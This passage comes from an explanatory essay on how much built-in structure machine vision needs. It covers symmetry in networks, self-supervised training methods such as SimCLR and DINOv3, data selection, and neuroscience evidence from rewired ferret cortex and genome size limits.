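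This is good evidence that a learner can find locality for itself, but the network's layer sizes still came from the shallow convolutional design. Under ordinary training, a plainer network with as many layers and weights, but with hidden layers of equal size, reached only 75.1%, compared with 78.6% for the network with the convolutional layer sizes. The approach also scales poorly, because the number of weights in these fully connected networks grows with the fourth power of the image's width. Going from 32 to 224 pixels would multiply the number of weights by 2,401, from 256 million to about 615 billion.

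The Vision Transformer, a patch-based transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2020, gave up most of the built-in locality with less computation. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, its larger versions did worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on a private Google collection of about 300 million labelled photographs, the largest version reached about 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 87.5% for the best convolutional network trained on the same collection.

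The Vision Transformer still has some knowledge of images built in, because it treats each patch as a unit and processes all patches with the same weights. *Scaling MLPs*, by Gregor Bachmann and colleagues (2023), went further and returned to networks built from fully connected layers. After training on more than ten million other photographs, these networks exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above Neyshabur's 85%. They remained far behind convolutional networks on ImageNet, so more data had made up for much of the missing structure but not all of it.

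### Building in more symmetry

Networks can learn with less built-in structure than convolution has, but researchers have also tried adding more. Convolution handles shifts but not rotations, so a network that has learned to detect a wing tip pointing right has to learn separately to detect one pointing up. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) added equivariance to quarter-turns, which are convenient because they move each pixel exactly onto another's position. They started from ConvNeXt, a modern design that they regard as the only one to rival vision transformers while keeping strict equivariance to shifts. Their version applies each filter in four orientations and keeps the four responses separate. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, the responses turn with it and swap places in a cycle.

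Both networks were trained from scratch on nine datasets, each with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images. The network with rotations built in was more accurate on every dataset and in all 27 pairs of runs, by an average of 10.3 percentage points, though it had a sixth as many weights. On photographs of aircraft models, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 29% for the other network.

The advantage of built-in symmetry shrank as the datasets grew. Hölzl and colleagues fitted a line on which it falls by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in training images, from about 18 points at 3,300 images to 10 at 27,000 and zero at 267,000. That last figure is about 11 times the geometric mean of their dataset sizes. In a similar comparison of two transformers, the gain averaged 10.5 points and declined less regularly.

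They then trained both networks on ImageNet before adapting them to the nine datasets. The order reversed, and the ordinary network won on all nine, by 2.8 points on average. This fits the idea that a million photographs teach a network what the extra symmetry would have given it. But the version with rotations had 8.4 million weights and the ordinary network had 50 million, so the smaller network may have had too few weights to benefit as much from ImageNet. The fitted line is also less certain than its decimals suggest, because it compares nine different datasets rather than one dataset at nine sizes. Without the aircraft photographs, the decline is 6.2 points per tenfold increase instead of 9.7.

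The symmetry added 28 points on the aircraft photographs, which had the strongest preferred direction, but less than two on microscope slides of tissue, which look much the same whichever way they lie. One might expect the reverse, since the slides have no natural "up". Dataset size may explain some of the difference, because the slides were the largest set. Another likely reason is that edges and corners occur at every angle even in a picture of an upright object.

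Accuracy also depended on how strictly the network enforced the symmetry. In one version, the last step discarded the orientation, so that a picture and its quarter-turn always got the same answer. This version was five points less accurate on average than the one that kept the orientation. On a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, it scored 28%, compared with 36% for the ordinary network and 39% for the version that kept the orientation. Orientation helps identify such scenes because floors are normally at the bottom of the picture and ceilings at the top. These results support the suggestion, made in the discussion of Brooks's essay, that designers should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

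Extra symmetry can also slow a network down. The quarter-turn network needed 37% fewer FLOP per image, but at first it processed fewer than half as many images per second as the ordinary one, because graphics cards are inefficient at many small calculations. Hölzl and colleagues had to rearrange the computation to match the ordinary network's speed.

### A contrary result from molecules

People who model molecules have a stronger reason to build rotational symmetry into their networks. A molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way it faces, and the forces on its atoms turn with the molecule. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million molecules. Their study tests the general claim that built-in symmetry matters less as training grows, though not on images.

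They found that built-in symmetry mattered more as computation grew. In each kind of network, the error fell as a power of the computation used for training, and the exponent was larger for networks with more symmetry built in, rising from 0.142 for a network with no built-in rotations to 0.403 for the most elaborate one. With ten times as much computation, the first network's error falls by 28% and the other's by 60%, so the gap keeps widening. When data was the bottleneck, ten times as many molecules cut the error roughly in half for the plain network and to less than a fifth for the elaborate one.

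The four networks differ in more than symmetry, for example in how many atoms they consider at once. But when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let the most elaborate design represent directions in finer detail, its power rose again. They also penalised the plain network during training whenever its predictions broke the symmetry. This left its power for computation unchanged, so the penalty was a poor substitute for building symmetry in. They point out that their largest models had to fit on a single graphics card, so the trend might not continue at industrial scale.

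Other evidence about three-dimensional data is mixed. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) describes cases in which networks trained on randomly rotated examples were more accurate when data was scarce, but networks with built-in symmetry improved faster as data was added. The reverse happened with the nine image datasets. The paper also notes that exact symmetry often makes networks slower and harder to train. The developers of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, found that they didn't need built-in rotational symmetry and left it out to keep the design simple.

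Lippmann and Hamprecht reject both the rule that symmetry should always be built in and the rule that it never should. That seems right, because a difference between the two fields could explain much of the disagreement. For molecules the symmetry is exact, and the programs that generate the training data compute the right answers to high precision, so a small violation remains a measurable error however much data there is. Object names are far coarser, so a network can represent a tilted aeroplane slightly inconsistently and still name it correctly. In photographs, the direction of gravity is also useful information. If this explanation is correct, built-in symmetry should keep more of its value for visual tasks that require exact geometry, such as estimating an object's pose, than for naming objects. Hölzl and colleagues expect this too, but they tested only classification.

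### Fitting the network to the data

Even a transformer has built-in preferences, and nobody chose them by working out what photographs or sentences need. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked how far the standard design is from the best one for a given dataset, and whether the best design for one dataset suits another. They tested on text, computer code and small puzzles, but not on images.

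Teney and colleagues changed the fixed functions inside the network. One is the curve that a unit applies to its sum before passing it on. In most transformers, this curve is a smoothed version of the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. They replaced it with a curve made of straight segments and let training move the corners freely. In some experiments, they also replaced the function that determines how much information each piece takes from the others.

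Their method has two stages. In the first, several networks with different random starting weights share one adjustable curve. They train the weights on most of the training data and the curve on the rest, which stops the curve from merely fitting the quirks of one network. In the second stage, they freeze the curve and train a new network from scratch, either on the same dataset or on a different one. If the new network learns better than a standard transformer, the improvement comes from the curve.

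The gains on the puzzles were large. Networks with an adapted curve learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times faster. On some tasks, standard transformers succeeded or failed depending on their random starting weights, while the adapted ones succeeded reliably. A standard transformer trained to copy sequences of up to ten items fails completely on longer ones. The adapted network copied longer sequences more accurately, though not perfectly, but its curve had been adjusted on sequences of up to 15 items.

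A curve adapted to one puzzle usually helped only with similar puzzles, such as addition with the digits written in reverse, and many curves made other puzzles harder to learn than they were for a standard transformer. On ordinary text and code, the gains were small, mostly under one percentage point in predicting the next word or word fragment of simple children's stories, but a curve adapted to one kind of text worked about as well on another.

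Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is rarely the best design, even among similar designs, and that one can often improve it for a narrow task by making it less general. This qualifies the finding of Goldblum and colleagues that one mild preference for simplicity works in many fields, because something more specific can work much better. *Scaling MLPs* is usually read as showing that a large enough network can overcome an unsuitable design. Teney and colleagues suggest that, if so, today's networks may have to be so large because their designs are unsuitable.

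This remains a conjecture for vision. Photographs may be like text, where the gains are small and transfer widely, or particular visual tasks may be like the puzzles. Counting objects or following a line through a tangle seems closer to the puzzles than naming an animal does. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data.

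### What it costs to leave the structure out

The amount of data that built-in structure replaces depends on the structure. Building in quarter-turns reduced the data needed for photographs by a factor of about 11. For locality between patches, the factor was somewhere between 1 and about 230, the ratio of the size of Google's private collection to that of ImageNet. For a fully connected network, the only guide is the theorem on rotations, which involves the square of the number of inputs. A full-size colour image has 150,528 numbers, and the square of that is about 23 billion, or roughly 18,000 times the number of labelled photographs in ImageNet.

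Brooks guessed that learning what convolution provides would take many orders of magnitude more computation, and for a fully connected layer he was right. The fully connected layer described at the start of this section needs about 5,600 times as much arithmetic per image as its convolutional equivalent. If it also needs 18,000 times as many images as ImageNet contains, processing them takes about 100 million times as much arithmetic as running the convolutional layer through ImageNet once.

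Yet 100 million times a small number needn't be prohibitive. Training that layer on 23 billion images, once each, would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of the computation used in the largest training runs of 2025. A real network has many layers, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant, but even a thousand times as much computation would fit within such a run. The labels would be much harder to obtain. ImageNet's workers labelled about a million photographs, and nobody has labelled 23 billion by hand.

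Transformers avoid convolution and come much closer to a general method with a small fraction of these resources. Built-in symmetry still helps a great deal when there are only a few thousand labelled pictures and no pretrained network. With a million pictures or more, experiments on naming objects suggest that most of this symmetry can be removed, but designers have had little reason to remove the last and least demanding piece, the use of the same weights for every patch.

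## Human design in the data and the training task

A transformer has little built-in knowledge of images, but people still choose its training images and training task. Li argues in the personal blog *Thoughts* that human knowledge "keeps moving upstream" as researchers automate one layer of the work after another. Vision could then depend on human design as much as before, but through the data and the task rather than the network. The argument that vision needs a designer depends partly on whether choosing them requires an understanding of how vision works or only the ability to see.

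### Photographs, labels and captions

People who take photographs usually point the camera at something, hold it upright and get most of the object into the frame. These habits make the network's task easier, but a network doesn't get this help with images from a camera fixed to a lamp post.

People also photograph some places far more than others. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-supervised model from Meta whose training pictures came mainly from public Instagram posts. On a test that groups pictures by income and region, the model scored 90.9 for high incomes and 69.6 for low ones, and 90.7 for Europe and 76.7 for Africa. The training pictures may not be the only reason for these gaps, since the test's categories could also suit some regions better than others.

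A network often fails on kinds of pictures that were missing from its training data. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained over 2,000 models with 17 methods on pictures in which they controlled object size, colour and other properties. When trained on small and medium-sized objects and tested on large ones, the models tended to predict a size they had seen in training. Building in convolution or rotations didn't solve the problem. The datasets were small and mostly showed artificial scenes, so the result may not hold for networks trained on billions of photographs.

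Labels used to be the largest human contribution, and researchers now need far fewer of them. According to a rough history by Siméoni and colleagues, the best network trained without labels scored 38.2% on ImageNet in 2018. DINOv3 scored 88.4% in 2025, compared with 89.5% for the best network trained with labels and 89.3% for the best one trained on captions or similar text. DINOv3's score still depends on labels, because a final layer has to learn which codes go with which names, and a name such as "leopard" can't be learned from pixels alone.

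Captions help models a lot in recognizing things that people invented. On one set of logos, DINOv3 scored 86.3% and PE-core, a model trained on captioned images, scored 99.0%. On traffic signs, the scores were 87.5% and 94.8%. Siméoni and colleagues explain that letters and symbols are much harder for a model to learn without text paired with the images.

### Two altered copies of one picture

One task for self-supervised training is contrastive learning, in which the network has to recognise which pictures are altered copies of the same original. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe a version called SimCLR:

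1. The program takes a batch of photographs, normally 4,096.
2. It makes two copies of each and alters every copy at random, by cropping it and enlarging the crop, changing the colours and blurring.
3. The network turns each of the 8,192 copies into a list of numbers, its code.
4. The program measures how similar the codes are, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.
5. Gradient descent changes the weights so that each copy's code becomes more similar to its partner's and less similar to the other 8,190.

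Suppose a batch has two photographs, a dog and a van. The first dog copy has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner (the second dog copy), 0.6 with one van copy and 0 with the other. The program divides these by a setting called the temperature, here 0.5, which gives 1.6, 1.2 and 0. It raises the number *e* to each of these powers and gets 4.95, 3.32 and 1. The partner's share of the total is 4.95 / 9.27, or 53%, and the error is the negative logarithm of that share, 0.63. If training reduces the 0.6 to 0, the share rises to 71% and the error falls to 0.34. Giving every picture the same code wouldn't work, because the partner's share would be only a third.

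The network isn't given labels such as "dog", but the alterations determine what it learns to ignore. If the program recolours a copy of an image and the network has to give that copy a similar code, the code can't depend much on colour. Cropping trains the network to ignore which part of the object is visible, and blurring trains it to ignore fine detail.

Recolouring also stops a network from matching crops by colour alone. Two crops of one photograph usually contain a similar mix of colours, and Chen and colleagues found that this mix is enough to tell photographs apart. If the colours are left unchanged, a network can match the crops without learning anything about objects. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes this as colour features suppressing the features for object class.

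Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the recolouring. To test the codes, they froze the network and trained one layer on ImageNet's labels. They also trained an ordinary network with labels from the start, using the same alterations:

| Recolouring strength | Contrastive learning | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |
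| 1, with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |

Stronger recolouring helped the contrastive network and slightly hurt the one trained on labels, probably because labels already indicate what matters. In contrastive learning, the person who chooses the alterations provides part of the information that labels used to provide. That person needs to know that crops of the same image share colours and that an object stays the same when the light changes, which is much less knowledge of images than a designer needed for SIFT.

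### When the alteration removes what matters

Suppose two species of flower have the same shape, but one is yellow and the other blue. If training sometimes recolours the yellow flower blue and requires its code to stay similar, the network has little reason to record colour, the only difference between the species. *Feature Dropout* (2022) gives bird species as a real example, and adds that telling the time of day in a scene requires brightness. Brooks's stop sign raises the same problem, since a network that ignores colour can't use the fact that stop signs are red.

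Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the damage from training with rotated copies of images. They trained contrastive networks on about 125,000 photographs, then tested how well a single layer could use the networks' codes to tell which of four orientations a picture was in. Accuracy was 61.1% without rotated copies in training and 43.3% with them, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy at naming objects fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

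Their remedy was to give the network several outputs. The first learns to ignore every alteration, and each of the others learns to ignore all but one. On photographs of 1,010 species, the first output alone scored 38.5%. Adding the colour-sensitive output raised this to 42.9%. Colour probably explains only part of the gain, because adding the rotation-sensitive output instead gave 41.4%, and either addition gives the final layer more inputs. With all the outputs, the score was 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for an ordinary contrastive network that also had several outputs.

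With this method, nobody has to know in advance which alterations suit the task, but someone still has to list the alterations. The right list differs from task to task. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the example of a flower, for which ignoring colour hurts and ignoring rotation helps.

### Predicting what is hidden

Masked prediction, the self-supervised task of filling in hidden parts of a picture, needs fewer such choices. To fill in the hidden wheel of a van, the network has to learn something about vans. The designers don't have to decide whether colour matters, because the network must predict the colours too.

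A drawback of predicting pixels is that many of them are both unpredictable and unimportant, such as those showing the exact blades of grass in a lawn. In joint-embedding prediction, the network instead predicts a code for the hidden part of the picture. A second network, the teacher, computes this code from the complete picture, and training can produce a code that omits the blades of grass. LeCun, who proposed this approach, sees it as a step towards programs that model the world. Siméoni and colleagues say it produces more powerful, higher-level features than pixel prediction does.

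But with learned targets, the teacher could give everything the same code, and the network could then predict every code correctly without learning anything. Designers therefore add safeguards. In DINOv3, for example, part of the error measure pushes the codes of different pictures apart.

People also still decide how much of the picture to hide, and both kinds of prediction usually start from random crops. The codes these methods learn have tended to be less useful without further training. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) lists ImageNet scores for models with only a final layer trained on labels. MAE, which predicts pixels, scores 78.0%, and I-JEPA, which predicts codes, scores 79.3%.

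### Training without alterations made for photographs

The same study tested whether methods that compare altered copies of an image depend on recolouring, as earlier experiments had suggested. In those experiments, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet fell by 27.6 percentage points when images were only cropped and resized, and the accuracy of a related method, BYOL, fell by 13.1.

Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on three datasets, ranging from ImageNet's million or so pictures to 142 million, and compared four sets of alterations. DINOv2 combines matching codes between crops with predicting codes for hidden patches. The table gives the results with 142 million pictures. Higher is better except for depth, where the number is an error.

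| Alterations | ImageNet | Species | Outlining | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, chosen separately for each copy | 84.4% | 73.6% | 45.6 | 0.413 |
| All, but the same colour changes and blur for every copy of a picture | 84.0% | 73.6% | 44.8 | 0.414 |
| Cropping and random resizing | 83.5% | 71.1% | 44.4 | 0.415 |
| Cropping only | 83.4% | 71.4% | 43.5 | 0.417 |

Removing everything except cropping and masking lowered the ImageNet score by one point. The second row, where both copies are recoloured in the same way, helps explain why the drop was so small. The network isn't trained to ignore colour, but it still sees more varied pictures. This version scored 1.3 points below the full set of alterations when trained on ImageNet alone, and 0.4 points below it when trained on 142 million pictures. Recolouring therefore seems to help DINOv2 mostly by making a small dataset larger, and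 adding real pictures can do the same.

The results also weaken the flower argument. If recolouring destroyed information needed to recognise species, removing recolouring should have raised the species score, but the score fell by about two points. On traffic signs, cropping alone beat the full set of augmentations, by 85.1% to 80.3%, in networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet. But cropping with random resizing, which also leaves colours unchanged, scored only 76.3%, so colour can't explain the gain. The harm that Xiao and colleagues found may be smaller with more data or a different method. Cropping alone did slightly better than the full set on five of six satellite and medical datasets.

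Training settings unrelated to images mattered more than recolouring. When Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet with only crops and resizing, it reached 49.6% accuracy with settings meant for large runs and 78.7% with settings meant for small ones. Changing only the size of the weight updates raised accuracy from 49.6% to 74.2%. Someone who had tried only the first settings would have concluded that alterations such as recolouring were essential.

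The study keeps some human design, including cropping, though Moutakanni and colleagues point out that cropping and masking also suit many other kinds of data. The gap between the full set and the simpler ones also grew from 0.6 to 1.5 points as the network got larger, so larger networks may need still more pictures. The developers of DINOv2 had also selected the 142 million pictures.

### What people chose in DINOv3

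DINOv3 is a transformer with 6.7 billion weights. Judging by its size and the number of patches it processed, its main training run took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1/2,800 of the largest training runs of 2025. Its developers made these choices:

- **The pool of pictures.** They started with about 17 billion Instagram pictures that had already passed the platform's moderation.
- **The selection.** They reduced the pool to 1.689 billion pictures with a balanced range of subjects. They then added pictures that resembled existing research datasets, and some of those datasets themselves.
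- **The layout.** They cut pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gave the network each patch's position.
- **The task.** Two large crops and eight small ones from a picture must get similar codes, and the network must predict the codes of hidden patches.

Training set the weights, and with them everything the network measures in a picture. Nobody specified an edge, a texture or an object.

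A network did much of the selecting too. DINOv2 gave each picture a code, and a program put pictures with similar codes into 200 million groups, then merged these in stages into 25,000. Sampling evenly from the groups keeps a common subject, such as selfies, from crowding out rare ones. Siméoni and colleagues compared the selections in shorter training runs:

| Training pictures | ImageNet | Species | Paris landmarks |
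|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8% | 70.1% | 63.3 |
| Balanced by groups | 85.4% | 81.3% | 85.2 |
| Similar to research datasets | 86.7% | 86.0% | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 87.0% | 85.9 |

Unselected pictures were nearly good enough for ordinary objects, while selection mattered much more for species and landmarks. Balancing, which was not designed for any particular test, accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on species and nearly all of the gain on landmarks. But the balancing relied on DINOv2's codes, and DINOv2 had learned from pictures that an earlier team selected.

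ImageNet had a large role for its size in training DINOv3. One batch in ten contained only ImageNet pictures, so over a million batches of 4,096 images, training used each ImageNet picture about 320 times and the average Instagram picture about twice at most. DINOv3 didn't use ImageNet's labels, but people had chosen the photographs to illustrate 1,000 named categories. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes a newer model that reuses both the dataset and the 10% share, so one team's choices can spread to other models.

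The developers also had to fix a problem that arose during training. After about 200,000 steps, DINOv3 kept getting better at naming objects but got worse at outlining them. Maps of the similarity between patches showed that, early in training, a patch resembled mostly the patches it belonged with. Later it also resembled many unrelated ones, which made objects harder to outline.

Their repair, Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier copy of itself. Both compute a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches in a picture, and the squared differences between the two tables are added to the error. If two patches of a roof had a similarity of 0.9 in the earlier copy and now have 0.6, that entry adds 0.3², or 0.09. The codes can change without adding to this error if the similarities between them stay the same. Outlining improved within 10,000 steps.

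The network supplied the target values, but the developers needed a little knowledge of vision to recognize a good similarity map. They also had to choose the earlier copy carefully, because a copy from the millionth training step made results worse. The repair has spread to other fields, and *HERO* (2026) applies it to microscope images of tissue. It may need adjusting for each use. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that one variant clearly improved the matching of points between views in a medium-sized network, but did not consistently improve it in a larger one.

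### The loophole in the bitter lesson

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge covers what researchers write into programs but not what other people put into the training data. A chess program can produce new games just by playing, but a language model needs text that somebody has written, so more computation is of little use without more text. By this account, scaling has made language models more dependent on human knowledge. Rogers also argues that generated text doesn't remove this dependence, because a model can produce more examples of how a summary looks but can't supply the facts in it. Sutton said in 2025 that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

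In the full essay on the ICLR machine learning conference's blog, she adds that developers now select training data to do well on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the older AI practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now use hundreds of examples in place of each pattern.

The point about benchmarks applies quite well to vision. DINOv3's developers searched for pictures that resembled research datasets, and they gave ImageNet a tenth of the training. The rest of the argument applies only in part, because Rogers limits her claim to fields where human knowledge is a big part of what the model has to learn. Depth, outlines and movement depend on light and solid objects, which a camera records whether or not anyone understands them, while names, writing and logos are human conventions. DINOv3's results fit this division, since it did better than caption-trained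 models at tasks such as outlining and worse at logos and traffic signs.

The division isn't clean, because people chose the subjects and framing of the Instagram photographs. Video that nobody framed would be a better test, and networks trained on recordings from children's head cameras come close to it.

### Knowledge that nobody has to understand

Defenders of general methods can reply that people can add knowledge to data without understanding how vision works, which is not true of adding it to code. To improve SIFT, someone had to understand how brightness changes behave when an object turns or moves away. Instagram's users contributed 17 billion pictures without trying to improve machine vision, and few of them could have explained how they see. ImageNet's labellers didn't need a theory of vision either, and neither do people who write captions.

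For photographs and captions, this is a good answer to the argument that machine vision needs a designer who understands visual processing. It is weaker for recolouring and Gram anchoring, where researchers did use what they knew about images. With 142 million pictures, recolouring added about one point on ImageNet. There is no similar evidence yet that more data would make Gram anchoring unnecessary, and DINOv3's outlining got worse as training went on.

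Data also grow only where people have a reason to produce them. Another billion Instagram posts might add few pictures of low-income homes, and probably none of babies in the road, which Yuille and Liu found were missing from driving datasets. Someone has to notice such a gap and arrange to get the missing pictures, which requires knowing where people will use the system but no theory of how vision works.

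## What animals and children bring to seeing

Brains are a natural example for people who think general methods suffice, because animals learn to see without captions, labels or photographs that somebody has framed. The other side can also cite brains, because each one grows from a plan that evolution found through an enormous amount of computation. The two sides disagree about whether that plan contains a learning procedure that suits any sense, a layout that suits images, or finished circuits for edges and faces.

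### Seeing with the auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for a general learner comes from ferrets that saw with the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Signals from the eye usually reach the primary visual cortex (V1) through a relay in the middle of the brain called the visual thalamus. Sound signals reach the primary auditory cortex (A1) through a separate relay. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT removed the normal input to the auditory relay in newborn ferrets, and fibres from the eye grew into it instead. A1 then developed on signals from the eye, although the researchers had not operated on A1 itself.

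In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) showed four of these ferrets striped patterns at various angles and measured where the cortex responded. Many neurons in V1 respond best to edges at one particular angle. Neighbouring neurons usually prefer similar angles, and all the preferences meet at points called pinwheel centres, like slices of a pie. Rewired A1 had the same kind of arrangement, and its neurons were as sharply tuned as those in V1. In two ordinary ferrets, the same method found no response to visual patterns in A1.

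Connections inside the cortex had changed too. A tracer injected at one point marked about 12 separate clusters of connected cells in V1, about 12 in rewired A1 and about four in ordinary A1. But the rewired map was less orderly than the one in V1. It had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in V1, and its patches of cells that preferred the same angle were larger and less evenly spaced.

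*Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) reviews a follow-up experiment that tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference, but destroying the rewired A1 nearly eliminated responses to light while leaving those to sound intact. The ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones through this pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur called the results dramatic evidence of the brain's ability to adapt, but added that the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

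*Against cortical reorganisation* denies that A1 took on a new function. By its definition, a region reorganises only if it gets a new input, performs a computation that it doesn't normally perform, and supports new behaviour by doing so. A1 and V1 already share a basic circuit, in which input arrives in the fourth layer of the cortex, neurons that excite one another amplify it, and inhibition between neighbours adjusts it. Rewired A1 may therefore have run its usual operation on an unusual input. The review also points out that detecting a light doesn't require the orientation map. (Telling stripes apart by width takes more than detection, but it doesn't require the map either.)

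This is a good objection to the idea that any piece of brain can do any job, and nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex. But the objection supports most of the case for a general learner for the senses. If A1 and V1 do the same thing to whatever arrives, one procedure handles both sound and images, and the preference for edges comes from the input. That is close to the third grade of generality, which covers natural sensory data of any kind. It falls slightly short because a map of visual space still formed in A1, so the ferrets never faced anything as hard as LeCun's scrambled optic nerve.

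### One procedure for the whole cortex

Computer models can show whether such a procedure is possible. *Visual Cortex as a General-Purpose Information-Processing Device* (Bednar, 2012) describes model neurons that start out unspecialized and use local learning rules, which change a connection using only the activity near it, whereas backpropagation has to carry the error back through the whole network.

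Suppose a neuron receives three fibres, A, B and C. A and B come from neighbouring points in the eye and fire together, while C comes from a point far away and fires alone. Their weights start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Whenever fibres fire, the neuron's output is the sum of their weights. Each active fibre's weight then grows by a tenth of that output, and the neuron rescales all three weights so that they add up to 1.

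- A and B fire. The output is 0.7, so both gain 0.07, and rescaling gives weights of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.26.
- C fires. The output is 0.26, so C gains 0.026, and rescaling gives about 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28.

C's connection has weakened even though C fired as often as the others. If this continues, the connection will drop to zero and the neuron will respond to only one small neighbourhood, although nothing in the rule refers to neighbourhoods.

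Bednar's model is much richer than this. It starts with a generic architecture and develops the preferences for orientation and colour found in monkeys' V1, the smooth maps of those preferences, and interactions between neurons that account for some visual illusions. This is good evidence that a general procedure could produce V1, but weaker evidence that one actually does. V1 is also only the first stage of cortical vision, and reproducing its maps isn't enough to recognise an object such as a van.

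According to a bolder theory, most of the brain is a universal learning machine. On this view, genes supply the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small set of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. In online debates of the 2010s, supporters cited the rewired ferrets, blind people who navigate by clicking and seem to process the echoes in visual cortex, and devices that let blind people see crudely by feeling images on the tongue. The rival theory, evolved modularity, holds that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a particular problem, such as recognising faces.

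Critics replied that when one region of cortex takes over another's function, it never works as well as the original. They also pointed out that each function is found in nearly the same place in every person's cortex, and to a large extent across species. If every part of the cortex learned in the same way, they argued, functions should end up in different places in different brains, just as the units of a neural network take on different roles when it is retrained from new random weights. A person born with a malformed region should also be able to learn its function elsewhere in the cortex.

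The consistent locations of visual regions are weaker evidence that genes specify the processing than they seem. V1 handles vision in every brain because the fibres from the eye lead there, and regions that depend on V1 are likely to form nearby. To produce this pattern, genes would have to fix only the routes. In the ferrets, changing the route also changed much of the processing.

The failure of functions to move to other parts of the cortex is harder to dismiss. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities, although their brains should be the most able to reorganise. When language recovers after damage to the left side of the brain, it tends to use the matching areas on the right, which also process some language in healthy people. Similarly, touch and sound mostly affect the higher visual areas in blind people,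 and those areas may respond to touch in sighted people too. The cortex therefore seems quite flexible about which sense it serves, but much less able to replace one kind of circuit with another.

### What fits in the genome

Anything an animal inherits has to pass through its genome, apart from what the mother's body provides. Zador, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), works out how narrow this passage is. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with over 1,000 connections each, or at least 10^14 connections. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome has three billion letters worth two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. The list is about 600,000 times too long, even if genes did nothing except wire the brain. (Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what these figures give.)

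A small animal doesn't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a list of its connections takes only about 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes. Worms of the same inbred strain also have largely the same wiring. A large brain has to grow from rules instead. For example, the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours would wire a grid of any size.

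Zador concludes that animals owe most of their abilities to inheritance rather than to clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig even when another species raises them. Mice also react defensively to a looming shape, which may help them escape birds of prey. Evolution favours inborn abilities because learning takes time that a young animal may not have. If two species end up equally capable, one born with 98% of its adult ability will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest.

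If genes can't list the brain's connections, the details have to come from compact rules and from activity in the growing brain. Zador suggests that this limit on genetic information selects for generic rules, which are more likely to work in new situations, and notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. The small size of the human genome may even be useful, since evolution can produce much longer ones, such as the marbled lungfish's, which is more than 40 times as long.

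Yet a genome far too small to hold a wiring list still has room for a lot of knowledge about images. The 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer have 34,848 weights, which at eight bits each would take up about one part in 20,000 of the human genome. All of AlexNet would fill less than a third of it. DINOv3's 6.7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would need about 18 genomes. These figures are only a rough guide to the upper limit, because genes don't store weights the way a computer file does and most of them serve other functions. The genome's limited size mainly rules out inheriting the full detail of an adult's brain, and it can't settle whether edge detectors are innate.

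Zador's argument also changes how one should compare a network's training with a child's. One network for answering questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many answers. But a network that starts from random weights has to learn both what an animal learns in its lifetime and what the animal inherits through evolution, so the number of examples doesn't by itself show that the network learns inefficiently. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning".

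### Edges before the eyes open

The standard example of inherited vision is the preference of neurons in the visual cortex for edges at particular angles. Researchers find this preference even in animals whose eyelids have been kept closed since birth. Ocular dominance columns, the bands of V1 that respond more to one eye than to the other, can also form in animals that have had no input from the retina since early in development, according to earlier work that Sharma and colleagues cite.

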